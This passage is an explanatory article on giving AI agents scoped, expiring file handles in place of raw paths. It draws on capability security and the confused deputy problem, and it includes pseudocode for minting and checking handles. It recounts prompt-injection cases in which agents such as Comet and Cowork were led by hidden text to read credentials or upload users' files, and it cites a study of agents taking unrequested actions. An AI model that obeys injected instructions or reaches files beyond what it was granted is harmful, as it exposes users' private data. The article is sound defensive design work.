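# Scoped, expiring file references for AI agents

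## Why a file path gives an agent too much

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a computer by calling tools, which are programs that read a file, run a command or submit a form on a website. Many agents refer to a user's file by its path, which is text that gives the file's location on disk, such as `/Users/maria/Documents/cv.pdf`. With a file reference, the agent instead receives a handle, a string with no meaning of its own, and trusted software on the user's side records which file the handle stands for and what the agent may do with it. The idea comes from capability security, a line of work on operating systems that began in the 1960s.

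Suppose Maria asks an agent to upload her CV to a job site, and the agent has an upload tool that takes a web address and a file path. She wants to share one document, but the tool accepts any path and runs under her account, so it can open any file she can, including tax returns, medical letters and a text file of passwords. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), which describes a platform for staging attacks on agents, adds SSH keys (files that log a user in to other computers) and command-line configuration files. Changing one of these can give an attacker lasting access.

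### From a tool call to an open file

A model accesses files only through an application, called the host. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes how the model emits a structured request, consisting of a tool's name and some arguments, and the host carries out the operation and puts the result back into the conversation. With the file viewer in Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the host takes the path from the request, reads the file and returns the contents. So the path is text that the model generated, and it gives access to the file only because the host has permission to open it.

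Between those two points, many hosts check little more than whether a call is well formed. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the defaults of three agent toolkits: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limited which tools a model could call, but none checked by default whether anyone had authorised the values in a call. In a demonstration on a mock payment system, LangChain's default code redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number was a valid string. The audit was about payments, but the same gap applies to files, because the path of a private key is as well formed as the path of a CV.

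Coding agents are more careful, at least with their own tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) compared six major hosts. When the agent tries to read a file outside the project folder where the user started it, three hosts prompt the user, two block the read, and one allows it. All six allow reads inside the project folder without prompting. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, confirms that its reading tools prompt for paths outside the working folder, though on several paid plans sessions start in a mode where a classifier answers most prompts instead of the user.

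These limits help, but they apply to whole folders, and a folder usually holds much more than the one file the task needs. They also apply only to tools the host built. Many tools are separate programs that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for linking AI applications to tools and data. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) notes that such a program running on the user's machine typically has all of the user's file permissions, and that the host's approval prompt does not limit which paths the program can open.

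Security researchers call this kind of permission ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. In the paper's example, a program calls the Unix function `open()` with a file name but no credentials, and whether the call succeeds depends on the account the program runs under. An agent runs under the user's account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems feature by feature, found no file permission that belongs to the agent itself.

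### Prompt injection

Maria's broad permissions would matter less if the model only wrote down paths that she wanted. It may not, because of prompt injection, in which a model follows text in a file, web page or tool result as if its user had written it. An ordinary program keeps its code apart from the data it processes. Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026) explains that a language model instead receives instructions and data as one combined input, with no clear line between them. A job advertisement could therefore contain a sentence, invisible to Maria, that tells any agent filling in the form to attach a second file.

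Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* demonstrates an attack on Comet, Perplexity's commercial web browser with a built-in agent. When the user asked Comet to accept a calendar invitation, text further down in the invitation got the agent to look through local folders, open a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside server. The attack needed no conventional software bug. Browsers have always been able to display local files, which was tolerable when only the person at the keyboard could open them.

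Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant that works on a folder the user connects to it, had a similar problem in January 2026. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a document in the connected folder, and the agent uploaded another of the user's files to a stranger's account without any human approval, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*. Even text on the user's own disk can be untrustworthy. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, reports an attack caught on a customer's machine in which a website plants a file of agent instructions in the Downloads folder.

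Stronger models resist attacks better. In a test of 27 models that Mellafe Zuvic summarises, the cheaper ones attempted the unauthorised action in about 60% of trials on average and the flagship models in about 19%, with one flagship at zero. Model strength is still a weak basis for a permission system because, as Zenity Labs points out, an attacker can practise on a private copy of the product as often as necessary and then send the real target a single message.

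### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) is the classic account of this kind of failure. It describes an incident involving file names about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. A customer running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language and wrote them to a file called (SYSX)STAT, so Tymshare gave it permission to write in SYSX.

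The billing records were in that directory too, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened it. The compiler wrote its output over the records, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. He then explained why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler could reject output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to want those. It could reject anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access to SYSX, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. It could reject (SYSX)BILL by name, but then somebody would have to revise the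 compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of two permissions it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Perplexity had a similar problem when it fixed Comet. It blocked the agent, in code, from opening addresses that point to local files, and Zenity Labs praised this because it did not leave the decision to the model. But such a filter has to cover every way of writing an address, and Zenity then found one that got past it. A second patch blocked that one in February 2026.

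*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) classifies prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content uses the human user's authority. An agent is arguably in a worse position than Hardy's compiler, because it can pick up a bad file name from anything it reads, while the compiler's customer could supply one only in a field meant for file names.

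### Capabilities and access lists

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and carries permission to use it in certain ways. *Early Capability Architectures*, a chapter of Henry Levy's history of capability-based computers, traces the word to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT used it in their design for a hypothetical operating system. In that design, every running computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A program referred to an object by its position in the list, so it could not even name an object that was not on the list.

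Most operating systems use access lists instead. The two are easiest to compare on a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each file, and the permitted operations in the cells. An access list is a column, kept with the file, that records who may use it. A capability list is a row, kept with the program, that records which files it may use. Since both come from the same grid, many people took them to be equivalent.

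Miller and colleagues argued that they are not, and two of their reasons apply to agents. First, an access list has to identify whoever is making the request. Maintaining lists of every running program is impractical, so the list identifies user accounts instead, and an agent running under Maria's account is treated as Maria. Second, an access list needs a separate set of file names that everyone shares. Anyone can then write down the name of a file they have no right to touch and pass it to a program that does have the right, as the Tymshare customer did.

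With capabilities, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing records because the customer had none. The compiler would have used one capability to write its statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output, without having to work out whose permission applied. Miller and colleagues conclude that if a file's name and the permission to use it cannot be separated, nobody can trick a deputy by naming a file they are not entitled to reach.

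They add that a program that holds several capabilities and tries each in turn until one works can still use the wrong one. Similarly, an agent that holds references to both a CV and a tax return can be talked into uploading the tax return.

### Contents, path or handle

Maria's host could give the agent the contents of her CV, its path, or a handle.

Giving an agent a file's contents instead of its path keeps the agent away from every other file. But it also puts the whole document into the model's context, the text the model works from, and for a hosted model that means sending it to the company that runs the model. The document stays in the context because, in the loop that Anthropic documents, each new request repeats the earlier messages. Any instructions hidden in the document enter the context too, and the model can copy any part of the document into a later tool call. This arrangement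 is reasonable for summarising a letter but close to unusable for uploading a scan, because a three-megabyte scan encoded as text runs to about four million characters, and the model would have to reproduce all of them without a mistake.

A path takes up only a few words of context, and the file can go from disk to website without passing through the model. But the path can reveal private information, since it often contains the user's name and may include a folder name such as "Divorce". The more serious problem is that a model that can write one path can write any other, so the user loses control over which files the agent can use.

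A handle is as short as a path and reveals neither the file's location nor its contents. The model puts it in the upload call, and the host finds the matching record, checks its restrictions (which website, for how long, how many times) and opens the file. If the model invents a handle, the host finds no record and opens nothing. But someone has to choose the file beforehand, so the agent cannot search Maria's folders for her latest CV. The agent also cannot notice that a file is the wrong one without reading it. If the task requires reading the file, its contents enter the context anyway and most of the privacy gain is lost.

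Handles also fall short in one respect of Dennis and Van Horn's 1966 design, in which the system kept the capabilities itself and programs referred to them only by their position in a list. A language model produces text, so the handle it passes to a tool has to be text, which can leak out of a conversation. The restrictions therefore belong in the host's record, where the model cannot edit them.

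### What a handle leaves open

The host opens the files, so a malicious host can open any file the user can and ignore its own records. A scheme based on handles therefore has to assume that the host is trustworthy. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), which describes a permission system for agents, explicitly makes the same assumption. It trusts the enforcing software and the permissions that software receives, but not the agent or the model.

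The protection a handle gives also depends on the agent's other tools being equally strict. If Maria's agent can run shell commands under her account, an injected instruction can make it open a file there by its path, bypassing the handle. Some attacks don't involve local files at all. The Decoder's *A calendar invite is all it took to hijack Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that Zenity's researchers also led Comet into a user's signed-in 1Password account and extracted passwords. No restriction on file access would have prevented that.

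If Maria picks the wrong document, the host will deliver it. Sharma and Grossman concede that access control can keep an agent's actions within what the user permitted but cannot ensure that they are the right actions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that people tire of approval prompts and tend to grant more than a task needs. A mistake exposes less when the user chooses single files than when they connect a whole folder, but choosing single files probably means more choices and more of these prompts. A handle also doesn't control what the recipient does with a file. The job site's copy of the CV remains after the handle expires.

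## A file reference worked through step by step

Maria now wants an agent to send her tax return, `tax-2025.pdf`, to her accountant's website. She permits one upload, to that site only, within the next ten minutes. The file reference below is an illustration that combines parts of published designs. The closest published combination is the token in *AgentCap* (2026), a proposal for checking agents' tool calls as they run. That token specifies an agent, an action, a resource, a declared intent, a session, an expiry time and a limit on the number of calls. It has no separate field for the website that receives a file, so the example takes that part from other designs.

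### The host's record

Maria picks the file in a dialog that the host displays. The host then mints a reference, meaning it writes a record like the one below and gives the agent the handle. Resolving the handle means checking a later tool call against that record and opening the file.

| Field | Example | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | `f_` and 22 random characters | Guessing, or naming a different file | Copying from a log or a chat |
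| File identity | Path, device number, inode number | A different file placed at the same path | Edits to the same file |
| Digest | SHA-256 of the contents | Any change after Maria's choice | A wrong choice by Maria |
| Operation | Upload | Deleting the file, or reading it into the model's context | A harmful upload |
| Origin | `https://portal.accountant.example:443` | Every other website | Other people's accounts on that site |
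| User, agent, task | Maria, agent 7, task 31 | Another agent with a copied handle | The right agent following an injected instruction |
| Expiry | 14:10:00 | Later use | Misuse within the ten minutes |
| Uses left | 1 | A second upload | A first upload that was a mistake |

The device and inode numbers identify a file on disk regardless of its name. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from the file's bytes, so changing the file changes the digest. An origin is a website's scheme, host name and port.

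Without the user, agent and task fields, the handle would be a bearer token, a string that works for whoever presents it. Possession alone should not count as authorization. Binding the handle to a holder only helps if the host identifies the caller itself, because an agent that could give its own name in the call could also give another agent's. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a system in which each coding agent signs its requests with its own key. The signature distinguishes callers, since any program running under the user's account can connect to the component that opens files.

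### The algorithm

```
mint(session, picked_file, operation, origin, lifetime, uses):
    path = real location of picked_file
    file = open(path), refusing symbolic links
    handle = "f_" + 128 random bits
    records[handle] = {
        path, device and inode of file, digest of its contents,
        operation, origin,
        holder:    (session.user, session.agent, session.task),
        expiry:    now + lifetime,
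        uses_left: uses,
        revoked:   no,
        attempt:   none }
    return handle

resolve(session, handle, operation, url):
    r = records[handle]
    refuse unless r exists, is not revoked and has not expired
    refuse unless the session matches r.holder
    refuse unless operation = r.operation and origin of url = r.origin
    file = open(r.path), refusing symbolic links
    refuse unless file has the recorded device and inode
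    bytes = contents of file
    refuse unless digest of bytes = r.digest
    return bytes

consume(handle, url):
    in one transaction:
        r = records[handle]
        refuse if r is revoked or has expired
        if r.attempt = "unknown" and url = r.url:
            r.attempt = "sending"
            return r.key
        refuse if r.uses_left = 0
        r.uses_left = r.uses_left - 1
        r.attempt = "sending";  r.url = url;  r.key = 128 random bits
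        return r.key

upload(session, handle, url):
    bytes = resolve(session, handle, "upload", url)
    key = consume(handle, url)
    send bytes and key to url, following no redirect to another origin
    records[handle].attempt = "done" if a reply came, otherwise "unknown"

revoke(handle):
    in one transaction: records[handle].revoked = yes
```

The code allows for one upload at a time. A reference with several uses would need a separate attempt entry for each.

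The host counts the use only after every other check has passed. If it counted the use first, an attacker could waste Maria's only upload by getting the agent to try a wrong address.

The agent gets the same error for every refusal. *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 servers on AWS* (Akuma, 2026) uses one `unknown_handle` message for handles that are missing, expired, malformed or owned by someone else, so that a caller cannot learn from the error whether a handle exists. This also prevents an honest agent from telling an expired reference from a mistyped one, but the host can give Maria the real reason.

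Revoking the reference and consuming it both go through transactions on the same record, so one always comes first. If Maria revokes it first, the upload cannot begin. Once the upload has begun, revoking the reference cannot bring the file back.

### Five attempts

**A valid upload.** Maria picks the file at 14:00, and at 14:03 the agent calls the upload tool with the handle and an address on the accountant's site. Every check passes, the counter drops from one to zero, and the host sends the bytes it has just read and compared with the digest.

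**The wrong website.** Suppose that at 14:02, before the real upload, the agent reads an email with a hidden instruction to send the return to `https://portal.accountant.example.files.example`. The address begins with the accountant's host name but belongs to another site. The host refuses, and Maria's one use is still available. Commey's system parses each address once, decides based on the parsed scheme, host and port, and sends the request to that parsed address. If two pieces of software parsed the address separately, they might interpret its destination differently.

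The origin check does not cover what happens within the permitted site. If the accountant uses a portal shared with other firms, an injected instruction could send the return to a stranger's account there, and the origin would still match. Commey tested the system against 74 attacks, and the two that succeeded both hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address.

**A second use.** At 14:05 the agent tries to upload the file again. The counter is at zero and the first attempt is marked as done, so the host refuses. This protection works only if the agent can't get a new reference by itself. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with one confirmation to transfer $500. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost and the agent asks again. An issuer that tracks only which tokens have been used then creates a new one, and the customer pays twice.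 Maria has to pick the file again to create each new reference. If a host created references automatically from a saved approval, it would have to count uses of the approval rather than of each reference.

**A late use.** The agent gets stuck on another step and does not call the upload tool until 14:12. One use remains, but the host refuses the call because the reference expired at 14:10. The host has to check the time rather than rely on a cleanup job to have deleted the record. Akuma's code does so because its database, Amazon's DynamoDB, can take a while to remove expired entries. The time must also come from the host's clock. An upload that starts at 14:09:58 is allowed to finish after the deadline, because the host checks the time only at the start.

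**A retry after a network failure**

At 14:04 the host sends the file, but the connection drops before the site replies. The accountant may or may not have the return, and published designs differ on whether this should count as a use of the reference.

Merge, whose product connects agents to business software, issues opaque file references that last an hour and work once. According to Merge's *File transfers*, only a successful call uses up the reference, so an agent can retry after a failure. This is convenient when the call clearly failed, but if the destination accepted the file and its reply was lost, a retry could deliver the file twice.

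*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) takes the stricter view that a use still counts unless the software can prove that the action never started. Its reasoning is that losing a permission is safer than using it twice. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body.

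Xu and colleagues let the agent retry with the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and return the earlier result. The pseudocode does the same. When the connection breaks, it marks the attempt as unknown. A retry to the same address before 14:10 keeps the key and doesn't need another use of the reference, but a retry to a different address on the accountant's site fails. The digest also has to match again. Similarly, *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents across several devices, resumes an interrupted transfer only within the same run and only if the source file is unchanged.

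The key does nothing if the accountant's site ignores it, as an ordinary upload form probably would, and the accountant may then receive two copies. The second copy is a nuisance but reveals nothing new. Schrock's rule would be the better choice for a payment, because a duplicate would be a serious error.

Xu and colleagues ran models from three families on 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, for a total of 10,152 runs. The models often retried with essentially the same call.

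### Two calls at the same moment

The counter can fail even when every check is correct. An agent may issue several tool calls in parallel, or two copies of it may be working on the same task. If the host reads the counter and writes it back in separate steps, the following can happen:

```
call A reads uses_left = 1
call B reads uses_left = 1
call A writes uses_left = 0 and sends the file
call B writes uses_left = 0 and sends the file
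```

Both calls found a use available, so the site receives the file twice, while the record looks as though one upload took place. The host therefore has to test and reduce the counter in a single indivisible step, which programmers call an atomic operation. In a database this can be one conditional command:

```
UPDATE records SET uses_left = uses_left - 1
WHERE handle = ? AND uses_left > 0
```

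The database runs the two commands one after the other, and only the first changes a row. The host sends the file only if its command changed a row.

Akuma's design gets the same effect with a version number. An update succeeds only if the version is still the one the caller read. In one of its tests, two interleaved calls both read version zero, and only one advances the record. Xu and colleagues tried eight simultaneous callers on each of their 282 actions, and their system admitted no duplicates.

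Atomic updates only help if every copy of the host uses the same store. Two servers with separate records could each accept Maria's single-use reference once. Schrock's draft therefore requires a shared store or, failing that, a statement that the limit applies to each server separately.

### Purpose and origin

Maria would probably describe her permission by its purpose, which is to let the accountant prepare her tax return. A host cannot check that purpose, because it receives a tool name and some arguments, and a model following an injected instruction can supply any explanation. Commey's system lets agents attach a statement of intent to each request. It logs the statement and shows it to a human reviewer, but never uses it to authorise anything.

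A system can enforce a purpose once someone translates it into an operation and a destination. Another Internet-Draft submitted to the IETF defines intent this way, as a tool identifier, a digest of the parameters and a target resource. In Maria's case, "for my tax return" becomes "upload this file to this origin". This translation loses part of the purpose, because the record doesn't control what the accountant does with the return afterwards.

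*RATION* (2026), a risk-based access control system for agents, automates the translation by having a model read the user's request and extract the permitted values for each tool argument, the largest permitted value in a single call, and limits on the total across calls. The prompt instructs the model not to add restrictions the user did not state. From "send my tax return to my accountant once", such a system could derive a permitted destination and a maximum of one call. It could also get the destination wrong, so Maria should see the actual address before she approves.

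Schrock's draft covers the case where the label stays untranslated. Suppose a permission for "research" passes to a second agent as a permission for "marketing". The software must decide whether the new permission is narrower than the old one. If no one has defined how the two labels compare, it can't decide, and the draft requires it to refuse.

Even with a good translation, the host cannot tell whether now is the right moment. An upload at 14:01 would satisfy every field in the record even if Maria wanted to check the totals before the agent sent anything. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, identifies this as a general weakness of permission systems, which check whether an action is allowed but not whether the user meant it to happen now. In one experiment it summarises, removing the sentence that stated the authorised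 scope raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%.

In the record, "origin" means the website that may receive the file, not the place the file came from, which is its provenance. Maria may have downloaded `tax-2025.pdf` from her tax software's website, but that gives the software company no right to receive it from the agent. This use of "origin" comes from browsers. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that each website in a browser is a separate trust zone with its own private data.

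Commey's system uses provenance to let an agent reread its own files. It records the digest of each file the agent wrote and lets the agent read it back, even if the file's name would normally require approval, because the agent learns nothing new from its own output. A host could also keep provenance as an additional field, for instance to warn Maria that a file arrived by email from a stranger, but it should not use that field to decide where the file may go.

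### Between the check and the opening

A path is a name, and the file it refers to can change. Suppose the host checks that `tax-2025.pdf` is the file Maria chose, then opens it by its path a moment later. In between, another program could replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects to another path, such as that of her password file. The host would then have checked one file but sent another. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. An agent that can run scripts can easily cause it, but so can ordinary software, because many programs save a document by writing a new file and moving it over the old one.

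OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, had this flaw at least twice in 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026), a vulnerability notice from March, describes code that validated a media file's path and then read the file in a separate step. Redirecting a symbolic link between the two steps could expose files outside the agent's permitted folder. In May, OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) recorded a similar flaw in another part of the program. The fix opens the file, without following links where the system allows that, and then checks the file it opened.

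That order matters. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general remedy as binding early to a stable reference and doing everything else through it. Commey's system starts from an open folder and walks down the path one component at a time, refusing any symbolic link. It then compares the inode of the file it reached with that of the file it checked. Even so, Commey found eight flaws in the system during development, seven of them gaps between a name and the object it refers to.

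Hard links need a separate check because a hard link is a second, equally valid name for the same file, so there is no redirection for the host to refuse. If an attacker gave Maria's private key a second name, `tax-2025.pdf`, and she picked it, the inode and digest would match. A host can count a file's names and refuse the file if it has more than one. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code does this for browser uploads, although it also rejects some harmless files in software projects as a result.

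Once the host has the right file, it can hold on to it in several ways:

| Remedy | How it works | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open file descriptor | The host opens the file when Maria picks it and keeps it open | Still leads to the same file if someone renames or replaces the path | Another program can edit the contents in place; the descriptor disappears if the host restarts |
| Snapshot | The host makes a private copy when Maria picks the file | Sends exactly what she chose and survives a restart | Leaves a second copy of a sensitive document to protect and delete; misses later corrections |
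| Digest | The host stores a fingerprint and compares it at upload | Detects replacement and editing without a stored copy | Cannot restore the original; the host must read the whole file |

A digest still leaves a gap if the host computes it and then opens the file again to send it, because the file can change in between. The pseudocode avoids this by reading the file into memory once, then checking and sending those same bytes. If Maria corrects a figure at 14:02, the upload fails and she has to choose the file again. For a tax return, that is probably better than a snapshot, which would send the old figures without warning. For a 100-megabyte video, a snapshot would be more practical. Merge's service uses this approach. The application uploads a copy in advance, and Merge deletes it after the reference is used.

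Measures aimed at the model seem to achieve much less. Rashidi cites a study of 66 tasks in which combining prompt rewriting, monitoring for changes and tool merging reduced the share of runs with such flaws only from 12% to 8%.

### Guessing a handle

A 128-bit handle has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker who makes a million guesses a second for a year makes about 3.2 × 10¹³ guesses. Against one live handle, the chance that any of them succeeds is

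3.2 × 10¹³ ÷ 3.4 × 10³⁸ ≈ 9 × 10⁻²⁶,

or roughly 10⁻²⁵. With a million handles live at all times, it would still be only about 10⁻¹⁹. A 32-bit handle, by contrast, has about 4.3 billion possible values, and the same attacker would run through all of them in 72 minutes.

The calculation assumes that the bits come from a cryptographic random number generator. A handle built from a clock or a counter can be just as long but easy to predict. The calculation also doesn't cover copying, which is a much more likely way for a handle to leak. mcpkit's *SEP-2567 — Handle Stores* documents a software library that creates 128-bit random handles but gives them no owner, no use count and, by default, no expiry. Nobody will guess such a handle, but anyone who has seen it and can call the tool can use it, unless the developer adds further checks.

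Engineers on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, have debated whether random tokens are worth the trouble. Jaju (2026) proposed them in *Validate file uploads using unguessable tokens* to stop a compromised part of the browser from uploading files that nobody chose. One reviewer asked what the tokens would add to a simple list of permitted paths. Another pointed out that the first version never deleted its tokens, so they would accumulate for as long as the browser stayed open.

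The same objection applies to Maria's reference, because most of its protection comes from the record. A host could keep every restriction in the record, let the agent refer to the file by its path, and refuse all other paths. That would handle the five attempts equally well. The random handle has smaller benefits. It keeps folder names private and separates two permissions for the same file, such as one for Maria's accountant and one for her bank. It also means the host doesn't have to decide whether two differently written paths refer to the same file.

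### Two published schemes compared

Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, define a capability as five items:

`c = (t, params, scope, ttl, σ)`

Here `t` is the tool, `params` restricts its arguments, `scope` is read, write or execute, `ttl` is the time-to-live, and `σ` is the capability issuer's cryptographic signature. Before each call, the framework checks that the agent holds a valid, unexpired capability for the tool, that `params` allows the arguments, and that `scope` covers the operation.

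For Maria, `t` would be the upload tool, `params` would permit only her file and the accountant's address, and `ttl` would be ten minutes. The framework would reject the wrong website and the late use. It would accept the second use, because nothing in the tuple counts uses. The tuple does not name its holder, so checking that an agent "holds" the capability requires information from outside the tuple. If `params` identifies the file by its path, the gap between checking the file and opening it remains. Acharya and Gupta acknowledge that they have not implemented the framework.

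Akuma's design comes with working code. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs MCP, published it in September 2026 as a reference for running MCP servers on Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Each handle is 128 random bits, and its record contains an owner, a kind, a status, a version and an expiry time, which the supplied configuration sets to 15 minutes after minting. The handles stand for datasets that a tool reads page by page, so they are meant to be reused and the design has no use counter. Applied to Maria's file, the design would stop the late use and any use of the handle by a different client, but not the second upload or an upload to the wrong website. The owner check is also weaker than it appears, because the supplied deployment has only one client and the check cannot distinguish between two agents behind it. Akuma places prompt injection outside the design's scope.

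| | Acharya and Gupta | Akuma | Merge | *AgentCap* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | Signed tuple | Random handle | Opaque reference | Signed token |
| Destination | Only as a tool argument | No field | No limit described | Only through the resource or action |
| Holder | Not named | Client | Organisation | Agent and session |
| Expiry | Yes | 15 minutes | One hour | Yes |
| Uses | Unlimited | Unlimited | One successful call | Call budget |

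Unlike a random handle, a signed token lets a service verify its restrictions without contacting the issuer. But the signature does not record how many times the token has been used. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), another proposal for signed agent permissions, puts a random 128-bit number in every token and warns that this number alone does not prevent reuse. *AgentCap*'s gateway likewise checks for revocation and the remaining budget on each call.

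Xu and colleagues compared two versions of their system. One gives the software executing the call a signed description of the permission, and the other gives it only a reference to a record on a server. When both used the same stored state, they prevented repeated use equally well. A single host on Maria's computer has to check its record anyway, so a signature would add little. A readable token would also put the details of her permission into the conversation.

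## How earlier systems handed over single files

### Open files without paths

Programs on Unix have been able to pass each other open files since the early 1980s. When a program opens a file, the kernel (the core of the operating system) checks that the program has permission, adds the file to a table it keeps for that program, and returns a small number called a file descriptor. The program then uses this number to read and write the file. It can also send the descriptor to another program through a local connection called a Unix domain socket. The kernel adds the open file to the recipient's table, and the recipient can use it even without permission to open the file by its path.

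A file descriptor's number only works in the program that holds the descriptor. If descriptor 5 is Maria's tax return in one program, 5 in another program is a different file or nothing. Someone who finds the number in a log therefore can't use it to open the file, as they could with a text handle.

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), use two Unix commands that copy a file to show what difference this makes:

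```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

When a user copies a file with `cp`, the shell, which interprets typed commands, passes `cp` two file names, and `cp` opens the files itself. It therefore needs access to every file the user might name. When the user copies the file with `cat` and redirection instead, the shell opens both files and passes `cat` two descriptors, which are all the file access it needs for the job. On an ordinary Unix system, however, `cat` still runs with the user's full permissions, so passing descriptors adds little protection unless something removes those permissions.

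*Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a 2010 extension to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. After a program calls `cap_enter`, neither it nor any program it starts can open files by ordinary paths or undo the restriction. They keep the file descriptors they already have and can receive more.

Capsicum also restricts the descriptors themselves. An ordinary read-only descriptor still lets its holder change the file's permission settings. Capsicum wraps the descriptor in a list of allowed operations, chosen from about 60, and a program that wraps it again can only shorten the list. A program with a descriptor for the folder `/lib` can open `libc.so.7` inside it but not `../etc/passwd`. Capsicum rejects every path containing `..`, including harmless ones, because two cooperating programs could otherwise move folders during the check and reach files outside the permitted one.

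In tests, the extra checks added about 0.06 microseconds to each operation. Sandboxing `tcpdump`, a network-monitoring tool, took around ten lines of code. Watson and colleagues thought the bigger obstacle was the programmer's work of dividing an application into parts and determining what each part needs. Neither kind of descriptor has an expiry time or a use count, and the sender has no general way to revoke one in Unix.

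### The file picker as a permission

In a graphical program, the user normally chooses a file in a dialog. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, pointed out that by choosing the file, the user has already given the program the permission it needs. The dialog could look the same to the user but give the program a handle to the chosen file, instead of a file name that the program then opens with its broad permissions.

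Yee calls this security by designation and prefers it to security by admonition, in which the system interrupts with questions such as "Are you sure?". Users know why a program needs a file when they pick it themselves, but they may not when the program requests it.

Capability researchers call such a dialog a powerbox. It runs outside the requesting program and can access all of the user's files, while the program gets only the file the user picks. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005), in *The Structure of Authority*, describe two experimental systems that grant access this way, a desktop called CapDesk and a prototype for existing applications called Polaris. They argue that a policy fixed when a program starts must either allow too much or require repeated prompts, because the files the user will want later cannot be predicted.

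Yee accepts that some programs, such as search tools and disk utilities, don't fit the model because they need the whole disk. The requesting program must also be unable to control the picker. capOS's *Standard App Capabilities*, an unimplemented proposal for an experimental operating system, requires a picker that the program cannot script, and warns that a program might draw a convincing fake. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard could also click in a real picker and give itself any file without Maria choosing it.

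**macOS.** Sandboxed Mac apps can at first access only limited parts of the disk. Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* explains that the system shows the open dialog in a separate process, then extends the app's sandbox to include the chosen file. Developers can request read-only or read-write access. If the user chooses a folder, the app can access everything inside it, including nested folders.

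Microsoft's *Analyzing CVE-2025-31191* (2025) describes the token that the dialog's process passes to the app. The token contains the file's path, details that identify the file on disk, the permitted operation and an authentication code computed with a secret key. The kernel generates a new key each time the Mac starts, so tokens stop working after a restart. For longer access, a separate system program converts the token into a security-scoped bookmark, which the app can store and later exchange for a new token. That program signs each bookmark with a key derived from a long-term secret and the app's identifier, which ties the bookmark to that app.

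In 2024, Microsoft found a way to forge bookmarks without breaking the cryptography. macOS kept the long-term secret in its password store and allowed only the signing program to read it. But a malicious app could delete the secret, replace it with one it knew, and sign bookmarks for files the user had never picked. Apple released a fix in March 2025.

Command-line tools cannot show a dialog. A developer quoted in *Sandboxing a Command Line Tool With Paths As Arguments* solved this by having the main app ask the user and pass the tool a bookmark. An agent's upload tool could get its file from the host in much the same way.

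**Flatpak**, a system for packaging and sandboxing Linux applications, has to support programs that can only open files by path. When the user picks a file, a service called the document portal makes it available at a path such as `/run/user/1000/doc/3fa9c1/cv.pdf`, where `3fa9c1` identifies the document. The portal records which apps may use the document and whether each may read, write, delete or share it. Access can end with the login session or continue until someone removes it. The path works like a handle because the portal checks its record before opening the file.

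O'Callahan (2011), a browser engineer, wrote that the web's file input, the "Choose file" button on upload forms, came by accident to treat the user's choice of a file as permission to read it. The browser shows the dialog, and the page receives the file's name, size, type and contents, but not the folder it came from. A script that tries to read the path gets a dummy such as `C:\fakepath\cv.pdf`, even on a Mac, because some older sites expected a path. Scripts can clear the field but cannot enter a path. The page can read the file repeatedly until the user leaves.

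### Grants between apps and online services

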